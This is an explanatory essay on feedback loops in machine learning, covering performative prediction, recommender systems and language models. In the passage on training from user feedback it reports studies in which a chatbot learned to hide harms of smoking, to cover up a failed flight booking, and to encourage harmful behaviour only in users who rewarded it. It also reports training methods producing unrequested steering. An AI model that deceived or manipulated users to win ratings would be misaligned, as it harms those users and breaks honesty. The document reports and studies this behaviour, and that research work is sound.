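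*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimal model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the optimal θ is 0.333, so the model gives red coins an 83.3 per cent chance of heads, but they land heads 76.7 per cent of the time. This overstatement adds 0.0044 to the error, but a 76.7 per cent coin is less random than a 75 per cent coin, which lowers the first term to 0.1789. The total error is 0.1833, slightly lower than the stable model's. If ε were 0.3, the optimal model would give red coins a 100 per cent chance of heads, and they would land heads 85 per cent of the time.

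An auditor checking calibration would pass the stable model and fail the optimal one. Retraining would also move the optimal model away from its optimum, because a forecast of 76.7 per cent fits its data best, and further rounds would lead back to 75 per cent.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues retell the example with loan applicants instead of coins and repayment instead of heads. Under the stable model, 75 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other repay. Under the optimal model, the rates are 76.7 and 23.3 per cent. The bank's error falls because the gap between the groups widens, but the second group does not benefit.

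### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Suppose that φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement. Writing Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on the distribution D,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's error on the data as they are now. Developers reduce it by learning. The part in brackets is the change in that error once people respond to the new model, and developers reduce it by steering. For the coins, with the stable model in use at the start:

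| Model and data | Error |
|---|---|
| Stable model on its own data | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model on the same data | 0.1944 |
| Optimal model after the coins respond | 0.1833 |

Judged by learning alone, the optimal model is a step backwards, with an error 0.0069 higher. Steering then lowers the error by 0.0111.

Steering in this sense does not require intention. When the developers first retrained from θ = 0 to θ = 0.2, they only wanted to fit their data, but the coins' response still cut the new model's error from 0.21 to 0.194. Influence on the data is also not always harmful. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and doing so changes its own data.

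In the coin example, the developers have to accept a wrong forecast to steer. An institution can avoid this by showing people one model to steer them and privately using another to forecast what they will do. Suppose the bank tells the first group that they are certain to repay and the second group that they are certain not to. In the coin formulas, 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second then repay. If the bank privately uses 80 and 20 per cent as its forecasts, its error is only 0.16. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that such pairs of models can achieve a lower error than any single model. They also studied institutions that have their own reasons to limit the deception, such as the risk that users might leave, and found that this self-imposed restraint did not protect users enough.

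### How far apart can the two models be?

Perdomo and colleagues showed in their original paper that every stable model lies within a distance of

2Lε/γ

of every optimal model. As before, ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model and γ is the least curvature of the loss. L is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. The split into learning and steering explains the formula. Let d be the distance between the stable and the optimal model.

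1. On the stable model's data, the loss forms a bowl with its lowest point at the stable model. Moving to the optimal model therefore raises the error by at least (γ/2)d².
2. The data distribution then moves by at most εd, which can lower the error by at most Lεd.
3. The optimal model ends up with an error no higher than the stable one's, so the reduction must cover the rise. That means (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, or d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

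By the same steps, the stable model's extra error is at most 2L²ε²/γ. Halving the sensitivity halves the bound on the distance and cuts the bound on the extra error to a quarter.

In the coin example L is 1, γ is 2 and ε is 0.2. The limits are 0.2 for the distance and 0.04 for the extra error, and the true values are 0.083 and 0.004. A developer who knew that people respond weakly could safely accept the stable model. A better retraining algorithm would not remove the remaining gap, which *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes as intrinsic to this kind of problem.

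When L or ε is large, the limit can exceed the distance between the stable model and any other model the developers could choose, so it doesn't rule out any of those models.

### Retraining towards the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that retraining can converge to the worst model available. In their example the data point is z = εθ and the loss is

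−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so θ shrinks toward zero whenever ε is below γ/β. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the coefficient of θ² is negative, so retraining converges to the point where the risk is highest.

Forecasting a coin with squared error can fit this formula. Take a single coin that is fair when the forecast is 50 per cent, and suppose that the true probability of heads follows the forecast four fifths of the way from there:

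q = 0.5 + 0.8(f − 0.5).

The developers start with a forecast of 90 per cent and retrain.

| Round | Forecast of heads | Error on the previous round's data | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | – | 0.154 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.148 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.184 | 0.211 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0.208 | 0.225 |
| Limit | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Each new forecast fits the existing data better than the one it replaces. In round 2, for example, the error on those data falls from 0.154 to 0.148. The coin's odds then shift closer to even in response to the new forecast, and the error rises to 0.189. Retraining ends at a forecast of 50 per cent, which has the highest error of any forecast. A forecast of 100 per cent would produce heads 90 per cent of the time and an error of only 0.10, and a forecast of 0 would have the same error.

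Retraining settles for this coin whenever ε is below 1, but the 50 per cent forecast is the best one only if ε is below 0.5, and it is the worst if ε is above 0.5. When ε is 0.8, the formula 2Lε/γ gives a maximum distance of 0.8, although no forecast can be more than 0.5 away from 50 per cent. The gap in error is at most 0.15 here because probabilities are bounded. In the general example, the gap can be arbitrarily large because it grows with the permitted range of θ.

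Miller and colleagues designed their example to make a point, so it does not show how often retraining ends this badly. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining ended far from the optimal model, or failed to settle, under simple, plausible shifts. "Worst" also means worst only on the chosen loss. The 50 per cent forecast is calibrated and leaves the coin fair, while the forecasts with the lowest error exaggerate and push the coin to one side. As with the student dropout forecasts, the error does not measure which outcome is better for people.

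### Finding the optimum means trying models on people

To find the optimal model, developers need to know how the data would change under models they have not yet deployed. Retraining tells them less and less about this, because as the updates shrink, successive models and the data they produce become nearly identical. The autopilot that never steered likewise could not learn what its helm did.

A good guess about the form of the response can save many trials. If the developers know that the coins' chance of landing heads changes linearly with θ, two deployments are enough. Red coins land heads 70 per cent of the time at θ = 0 and 75 per cent of the time at θ = 0.25. The slope is therefore 0.2, and the developers can calculate the optimal θ of 0.333 without trying it. Miller and colleagues propose this two-stage approach for larger models, in which developers first estimate the distribution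 map and then choose the model with the lowest estimated performative risk. If they assume the wrong form, they may choose the wrong model.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) assumes much less. The loss can change with the data at a rate of at most L, and developers must know a limit on the sensitivity ε. Each deployment reveals a whole data distribution, so developers can calculate how any other model would score on the same data. That model's true error after its own deployment can differ from this score by at most Lε times the distance between the two models.

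Suppose the developers of the red and blue coin model have deployed θ = 0.25 and know that ε is 0.2. On the data from that deployment, θ = 0 has an error of 0.25, and deploying it could change that error by at most 0.05. Its error once deployed would therefore be at least 0.20, which is worse than the 0.1875 of their current model. The same calculation rules out every θ below 0.05 or above 0.45, although the developers have tried none of them. A second deployment, at θ = 0.35, has an error of 0.1835, which rules out the stable model, θ = 0.25, as well as every θ above 0.39.

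Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the price of the search by regret, which is the total extra error of all the deployed models compared with the optimal one. After T deployments their algorithm's regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, no faster than

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

The number d measures how many directions the search has to cover, and it can be as large as the number of parameters. When ε is zero, only the first term, which comes from limited samples, remains. Otherwise the second term eventually dominates. Halving the guaranteed average regret then takes about 8 times as many deployments if d is 1, and about a thousand times as many if d is 8. So the guarantee is of little use for a large neural network unless the response has some simpler structure.

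Jagadeesan and colleagues also note that a traffic app's sensitivity can be thought of as proportional to its number of users. The most popular app would then have the most to explore and would expose the most people to its trials. In lending, a trial may mean refusing loans to people who would have repaid them. An institution would need more than a lower error to justify such trials, especially if the lower error comes from steering.

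### Can training find steering without being told to?

Everyone who steers in these examples either calculates the response or searches for a model that exploits it. Standard retraining does neither, because it treats the latest data as given. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether other training methods might produce models that steer even though no developer had asked for it. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data that an algorithm causes through its own behaviour.

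In their first test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. The shortcut is to predict more than 0.5 for the second number, which makes the first number exactly zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces the error later. A program passes if it doesn't use the shortcut.

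Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test, because each adjustment reduces only the present error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best and slightly varies their settings, such as the learning rate. Copies that happened to use the shortcut scored better over an interval, so the method kept and copied them. Programs trained this way often failed the test when the population was large, although the measure of error had not changed.

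The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. The developers set the program to value only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Programs again passed under ordinary training but often failed under population-based training with large populations. They sometimes failed even with an interval of a single step, which is too short for the later reward to count.

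Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's value from experience, showed how that could happen. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it rarely changed its move, its records mostly paired cooperation with earlier cooperation, which pays 0, and defection with earlier defection, which pays −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, even though defecting always pays half a point more at the current step. Setting a system's planning horizon to zero is not enough to make it short-sighted.

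Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers grew more interested in the topics it displayed and used it less if they disliked its choices. Across 20 trials, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that population-based training made them larger. This held only for programs with an accuracy above 60 per cent, and below that level it caused less change than ordinary training.

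These experiments used tiny programs in artificial worlds, and the recommender had a single layer. They still showed that whether a system learns to steer depends on both the error measure and how developers select among versions. A company that keeps whichever version of its app scores best in live tests is likewise selecting on results that include people's responses.

Later experiments found similar behaviour in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Over repeated rounds of training, the model learned to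 leave out the drawbacks, although nobody had told it to influence users, and many more of them took the harmful action. In another setting, where a flight booking had failed, the model sometimes learned to talk the user out of the trip instead of admitting the error.

In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so and to treat the others normally. This happened even when the users who rewarded it made up 2 per cent of the total. An average over all users could easily miss such behaviour, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase after training. However, other language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking scenario unrealistic. As in the 2020 tests, the designers had made sure that influencing people would be rewarded.

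Developers have already used real users' reactions to train a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, built from the "Love" reactions that people gave to Meta's chatbot. The developers combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The score based on "Love" reactions does not show whether an answer suited the user or changed the user's mood or plans.

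How far ahead training counts rewards also affects which kinds of steering it can reinforce. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of its prospects, which removes the training reward for multi-step schemes. A model could still learn to win approval within a single step, for example by giving a flattering answer that earns an instant "Love" reaction.

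## What happens when recommender systems learn from choices they have shaped?

A recommender system is a program that selects which videos, products or posts each person sees. Developers usually train it on what people have clicked, watched or bought. But people can only choose from what they come across, and on the largest platforms the system has selected most of that. Meta stated in a court filing that content from friends or followed accounts takes up only 7 per cent of the time people spend on Instagram and 17 per cent on Facebook, according to the Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026). Most of the rest goes to recommended videos.

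### One turn of the loop

Imagine a viewer who likes cooking and science videos equally and watches half of whatever an app shows her.

1. The app ranks its videos and happens to show her 60 about cooking and 40 about science.
2. She watches 30 cooking videos and 20 science videos.
3. The log records 50 views, 60 per cent of them of cooking videos.
4. The developers fit the next model to the log, and it estimates that she prefers cooking.

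If the next list has the same proportions as the log, she gets 60 cooking videos again, and a proportion that arose by accident becomes permanent. If the app shows only the kind of video with the most views, she gets only cooking. Her tastes haven't changed, so the error is entirely in the log, just as it was in the police records when the choice of patrols determined which crimes police recorded.

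Developers can correct for the app's effect on view counts by dividing views by displays. If a user watched 30 of the 60 cooking videos and 20 of the 40 science videos the app showed her, she watched half of each. But developers need a log of what the app displayed as well as what she watched, and the method cannot estimate her interest in a subject that the app never shows.

Correcting the record also cannot undo a change in her tastes. Suppose months of cooking videos make her keener on cooking, and she now watches 60 per cent of the cooking videos she is shown and 40 per cent of the science videos. The corrected record describes her tastes accurately, but the app helped to shape them. A third possibility is that her tastes stay the same while people who make science videos lose their audience and switch to cooking, which leaves less science for anyone to find, even with the recommender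 turned off.

Clicks can also be a poor guide to what people want for reasons unrelated to earlier recommendations. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. In October 2026 Meta introduced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, which gives the system evidence that does not come from clicks. But Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, so later clicks could outweigh them. Trattner argues that a topic someone explicitly removes should stay removed until that person changes the setting.

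### Simulated users with fixed tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied the effect of the biased record alone by simulating users whose tastes never change. Each of 100 users chose one item per round for 100 rounds, never the same item twice, while ten new items arrived every round. An item listed tenth had only about 16 per cent of the pull it would have had if listed first.

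Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that ranked items by how much each user would actually enjoy them. They paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and had five in common, their score would be 5/15, or one third.

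When the researchers trained a recommender only once, after 50 rounds, the paired users became slightly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, but this extra similarity then faded. When they retrained it every round after the tenth, the extra similarity kept growing, without a matching gain in enjoyment. This happened under every system except the random one. Users who lost the most enjoyment compared with the ideal tended to be the ones whose choices had moved closest to their partner's.

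The same problem affects tests of new recommenders on old data, because records collected under one system favour similar systems. Many researchers use ratings from MovieLens, a film site that makes recommendations by comparing users' past behaviour. Methods that work the same way will probably do well on those ratings, whatever viewers like. In preliminary tests, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the records to account for past recommendations could make users less alike and better off.

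### Restaurants that drop out of the data

In October 2026, Weng, Mauro and colleagues published a much more detailed simulation in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They used phone location records from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, with 8,000 simulated residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas. The residents made their recorded trips at the recorded times, but a recommender influenced where they ate. For each meal, it suggested up to 20 places that were within a realistic distance and still had room. The researchers retrained the recommender every week on the previous four months of visits, for about three simulated years. In a control version, they trained it only once.

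They measured two things that ordinary accuracy tests leave out. One was the share of food venues that no simulated resident had visited in the past three months. The other was income segregation. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of a person's time at venues spent around people from each quarter of the income scale, segregation is

S = (2/3) × (|s₁ − 1/4| + |s₂ − 1/4| + |s₃ − 1/4| + |s₄ − 1/4|).

The segregation score is 0 for someone who meets an even mix of the four income groups and 1 for someone who meets only one. Shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent give 0.2. The table shows the results for Boston, where residents' real visits gave an average of 0.291. Accuracy is scored between 0 and 1, and is higher when the places people went to are near the top of the list.

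| What the recommender ranks by | Accuracy on past visits | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Segregation, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own visits | 0.322 | 15.1% | 45.8% | 0.353 |
| Similar venues | 0.308 | 5.1% | 21.0% | 0.283 |
| Similar people's visits | 0.271 | 19.3% | 61.8% | 0.225 |
| Everyone's usual next stop | 0.066 | 12.0% | 47.1% | 0.182 |

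Across the four areas, retraining accounted for 55 to 75 per cent of the unvisited venues. A restaurant with no visits for four months disappears from the training data, so the system stops recommending it and the simulated residents cannot visit it again. The losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that already had few visits, and somewhat heavier in poorer ones.

The first of these four systems was the most accurate in every area, so a company choosing by accuracy would pick it. But it left residents 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than they really were. People often return to familiar places, so a system that predicts returns scores well on accuracy, but recommending those returns keeps people among those they already meet. The two systems that segregated residents least sent everyone to the same places, but left many other places empty.

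Weng and colleagues also tried giving less popular venues a bonus in the ranking, allowing it to reduce accuracy on past visits by up to 15 per cent. In Boston the bonus cut the share of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent and reduced segregation under three of the four systems. A company that tested the change only on past visits would measure the loss of accuracy but not these benefits.

A venue that goes unvisited in this study may still have customers, because the location data also covered between 65,525 and 290,977 other people in each area, whose visits the simulation left unchanged. In the main runs, residents follow the recommendations for every meal out. When Weng and colleagues lowered that rate in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited, but the order of the four systems by segregation stayed the same. Simulated restaurants also cannot cut their prices to win customers back. The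 percentages are therefore better evidence of how retraining can empty a restaurant than of how many it empties in practice.

### Do recommendations narrow what each person chooses?

Whether recommenders appear to narrow people's choices can depend on whether one compares users with different levels of reliance on recommendations or follows each user over time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They retrained eight recommenders every month and varied the share of choices that came from recommendations from 0 to 100 per cent. By the end, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played, while the differences on Amazon were small. Over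 time, however, each user's choices became more concentrated at every level of reliance.

The narrowing happened at every level, so the recommenders may not have been its only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40 per cent of their options came from their own past favourites and another 40 per cent from items popular with everyone, which could narrow a person's choices without any recommender.

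Recommendations had a clearer effect on the market as a whole. Barlacchi and colleagues measured this effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item sells equally well and close to 1 if a few items take nearly all the sales. In the Amazon data, one recommender raised the coefficient from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance. Other recommenders had weaker effects there, and the changes on Last.fm were mild.

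Several simulations have found that recommendations make each person's choices more varied but the whole population's choices less varied. Real users may behave differently. Weng and colleagues point out that a randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse.

### When changing tastes pays

If tastes can change, a system trained for long-run engagement may increase engagement by changing them. Suppose an app can show a viewer either 100 science videos or 100 true-crime videos a week. She always watches 60 of the science videos. At first she watches only 50 of the crime videos, but that number rises by 2 with each week of crime videos, up to a limit of 90.

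| Total views after | Science only | Crime only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 60 | 50 |
| 11 weeks | 660 | 660 |
| 52 weeks | 3,120 | 4,260 |

A system trained to get the most views this week will recommend science to the viewer. If the developers instead reward total views over any period longer than 11 weeks, recommending crime scores better, although nobody asked for her tastes to change. She also becomes easier to predict, because she ends up watching 90 per cent of what the system recommends, so it is steering her as well as entertaining her. The developers can't tell from the number of views whether she has found a new hobby or acquired a habit she would rather not have.

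Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in each of 100 items changes with use. If μ is the user's interest in an item, the chance of a click is

1/(1 + e^(−μ)),

which is 50 per cent when μ is 0 and about 73 per cent when μ is 1. A click changes μ by a small amount δ, which differs from item to item, and a display without a click changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The recommender showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps.

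The user's interests moved away from their starting point most slowly under random recommendations. They moved faster under two standard learning methods that mix popular items with untried ones, and faster still under a system with perfect information about the user's current interests. A more accurate model changed its user more. Interests moved fastest under a system that always chose the items with the largest δ.

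Jiang and colleagues describe that last system as maximising long-run engagement. This overstates what the system did, because it ignored the user's current interest and kept showing some items after the user had come to dislike them. A system that maximised clicks would drop those items and keep the ones the user increasingly liked, much like the app with the crime videos.

How far tastes move in such a model depends mainly on one assumption, which a simpler version in the same paper makes clear. Suppose that each time a user sees an item, her interest changes from μ to

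(1 + k)μ + b.

If k is between −2 and 0, her interest settles at −b/k. With b = 0.2 and k = −0.1, for example, it settles at 2 no matter how often she sees the item. If k is above zero, any interest that starts away from −b/k moves ever farther from it. People who get bored would have a negative k, and people whose interest reinforces itself would have a positive one. The main simulation assumed a positive k, so it could not have shown tastes settling. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly, which makes it hard to tell which assumption fits real people.

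For the self-reinforcing case, they recommend continuing to show some items at random and steadily adding new ones, so that no item comes up too often. But when they added a little noise to the system with perfect information, tastes changed faster, because the noise brought up items with a larger δ. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the change.

Krueger and colleagues' news recommenders and Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned ways to influence their users through training alone, though the users in both studies were simulated.

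### Do real people's attitudes change?

Experiments with real people have mostly measured political attitudes, but the largest effects have been on what people watch. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like website and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In the first three, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in 15 to 30 minutes. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others two took each side.

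The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. A fourth experiment compared sequences of increasingly extreme videos with sequences that stayed at the same level, and also found no substantial effect. The choice of starting video did affect moderates' views, so the surveys could detect some changes. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

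Longer experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Guess and others changed how the platforms ranked people's feeds and found no significant effect on affective polarization, which means hostility towards the opposing party, between two weeks and three months after the start. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment that substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Participants also saw less uncivil content and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but these changes did not reduce their polarization. Only a small part of what Facebook users see is explicitly about politics or news, which may help to explain why changing so much of their feeds had so little effect.

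Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that reordered participants' own feeds for a week. Moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down changed how participants felt about their opponents. The researchers selected posts by their content, whereas the Facebook experiment selected posts by their source. In the second experiment on X, Gauthier and others (2026) found that the platform's algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, concludes from such contrasts that the effects vary with the platform, the people and the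 moment.

Some effects may also be real but brief. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a study that asked Twitter users how they felt after each post. Compared with posts from a chronological feed, posts selected by the engagement-based algorithm left users feeling better about their own political side and worse about the other. This result doesn't show that the feelings lasted.

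### Replies that look like preferences

On a real platform, a biased record is easier to find than a lasting change in attitudes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They compared each person's ranking of these values with the values expressed in posts from accounts the person followed, and with the values X's algorithm promoted among those posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings had the same order, and −1 that one reversed the other.

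The average correlation was 0.30 for the accounts people had chosen to follow and −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figure was again about −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts to argue with them. Among Democrats, the values in the posts they replied to correlated slightly negatively with their own. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post would therefore see more posts of the same kind and argue with those too. The researchers have not tested this loop experimentally, and their evidence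 on personal engagement comes from only 961 actions by 149 people.

### What a short experiment can miss

Sceptics can reply that the large effects come only from models, where the designers decide how people react. Several findings from real platforms support them. In an experiment by Hosseinmardi and others, which Liu and colleagues describe, automated accounts imitated real users with a history of watching extremist videos on YouTube, then switched to moderate ones. The recommendations soon became more moderate too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a feedback loop traps people. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, used two large panels of Americans, one on the 2020 election and one on the pandemic, along with records of what they did online. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram had no statistically significant association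 with a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

These results are good evidence that recommendations don't quickly transform most users, but weaker evidence about slow feedback loops. In the Boston simulation, the share of unvisited restaurants levelled off within weeks when the researchers trained the system once, but kept growing for three years when they retrained it. A week-long experiment would have missed most of that growth. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* describes a longer experiment, in which Stray and others promoted civil posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The network lists the method as a way to reduce partisan animosity but rates the evidence for it as only "emergent".

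Longer experiments do not solve every problem, because a browser extension changes only its users' feeds. The people who write most of the posts have no reason to write anything different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that years of ranking by engagement have raised the hostile share of all posts from 10 to 20 per cent, and the ranked feed shows 25 per cent. An experiment that compares the ranked feed with a chronological one will find a difference of 5 points. The other 10 points are in both feeds, so the comparison cannot detect them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this limitation about the work of Guess and others, and Clementson argues that people gradually learn from ranking which messages spread.

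There is good evidence that social media gives politicians an incentive to attack the other party. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which such attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. This doesn't establish that politicians attack more often as a result, or that ranking rather than readers' own interest produced the engagement.

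Stalinski's experiment in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* comes closer to measuring a change in supply. A browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks, and what those users wrote became less toxic. So a ranking system can affect what people post by changing what they read, even if they never check which of their posts do well. The users also spent less time on the three platforms, saw fewer advertisements and moved some of their activity to other sites. A company that judged the change by time spent would probably reverse it, and a recommender trained on the same measure would tend to bring the toxic posts back.

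## Do language models change the people and texts they learn from?

A recommender system selects from things people have made, whereas a language model writes new text. It is the program behind a chatbot, and it learns to predict the next word from a huge collection of text. Much of that text comes from the web, where people now also publish what chatbots have written for them. The result can be a loop:

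1. People read a model's answers.
2. The answers change what they believe, how they write or where they ask questions.
3. Some of what they then write reaches the web.
4. Developers collect it and train the next model on it.

Most studies cover one or two of these steps, often with different kinds of model. So far only simulations have run the whole loop.

### A small bias that grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how people's judgements influence a model and how the model then influences other people. They used a simple image classifier instead of a language model. Fifty participants each saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers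 trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

Fifty new participants then worked with the network. For each set they gave their own answer, then saw the network's and could change their mind. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before they started working with the network, 56.3 per cent on average while they worked with it, and 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. They had learned the network's bias and were not just copying it, because they gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same set.

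The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers, with 3 per cent switched to "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of them "sad", it classified every set of faces as sad. If the faces give no clue to the answer, always choosing "sad" gives the lowest possible error rate, 47 per cent.

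The bias did not grow when people replaced the network. Participants who learned from the first group's answers said "sad" about as often as that group had, and the participants who then worked with these learners showed no significant change. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network, but in only 11 per cent of disagreements with a person.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. After participants saw these pictures, the share of their choices that named a white man as the probable financial manager rose from 32 to 38 per cent. But people also learn from accurate systems. In a task with moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm cut participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage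 points.

The experiments cover only one cycle of the feedback loop, because nobody trained a second network on the answers of people biased by the first. They also do not show how long the bias lasts.

Chatbots can influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others, in which flattering answers made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. People still trusted and preferred the chatbots that flattered them, so developers who train on users' preferences could make the next model more flattering.

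### Chatbot words in papers and in speech

Chatbots use some words much more often than people do, which lets researchers trace the models' influence on a large scale. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak and colleagues developed this approach for scientific abstracts. Their list of 379 marker words includes "delves", "potential" and "these". In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak applied the list to the full text of 1.2 million papers.

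They took each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate how often people would have used the word without chatbots. By that estimate, "these" should have appeared in 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50 per cent. Let β be the share of abstracts written with a model's help. If a word appears in a share p of unaided abstracts and a share m of aided ones, its overall frequency is

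q = (1 − β)p + βm.

Nobody can observe m directly, but it cannot exceed 1. Therefore

β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p) = 0.17/0.67 ≈ 0.25,

so models helped with at least a quarter of the abstracts. A set of many marker words gives a better estimate, because almost every aided text contains at least one of them. That puts m close to 1 and the bound close to the true share. With such sets, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers showed signs of a model's help by December 2025.

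The higher figure counts a paper even if its authors used a model for only one passage. In random 255-word passages from methods sections, the share was 32 per cent. The estimates also assume that people's own vocabulary would have followed its old trend, although some people may now copy chatbot words and others avoid them. The evidence that writing is becoming more uniform is clearer. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the two groups used them about equally often.

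A marker word in a paper may come straight from a chatbot without entering the author's own vocabulary, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have adopted the word. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied podcasts, and the researchers have since extended their data to April 2026. A classifier selected 824,634 episodes of spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers combined other words with a similar history into a comparison series to estimate how the word's use would have developed without ChatGPT.

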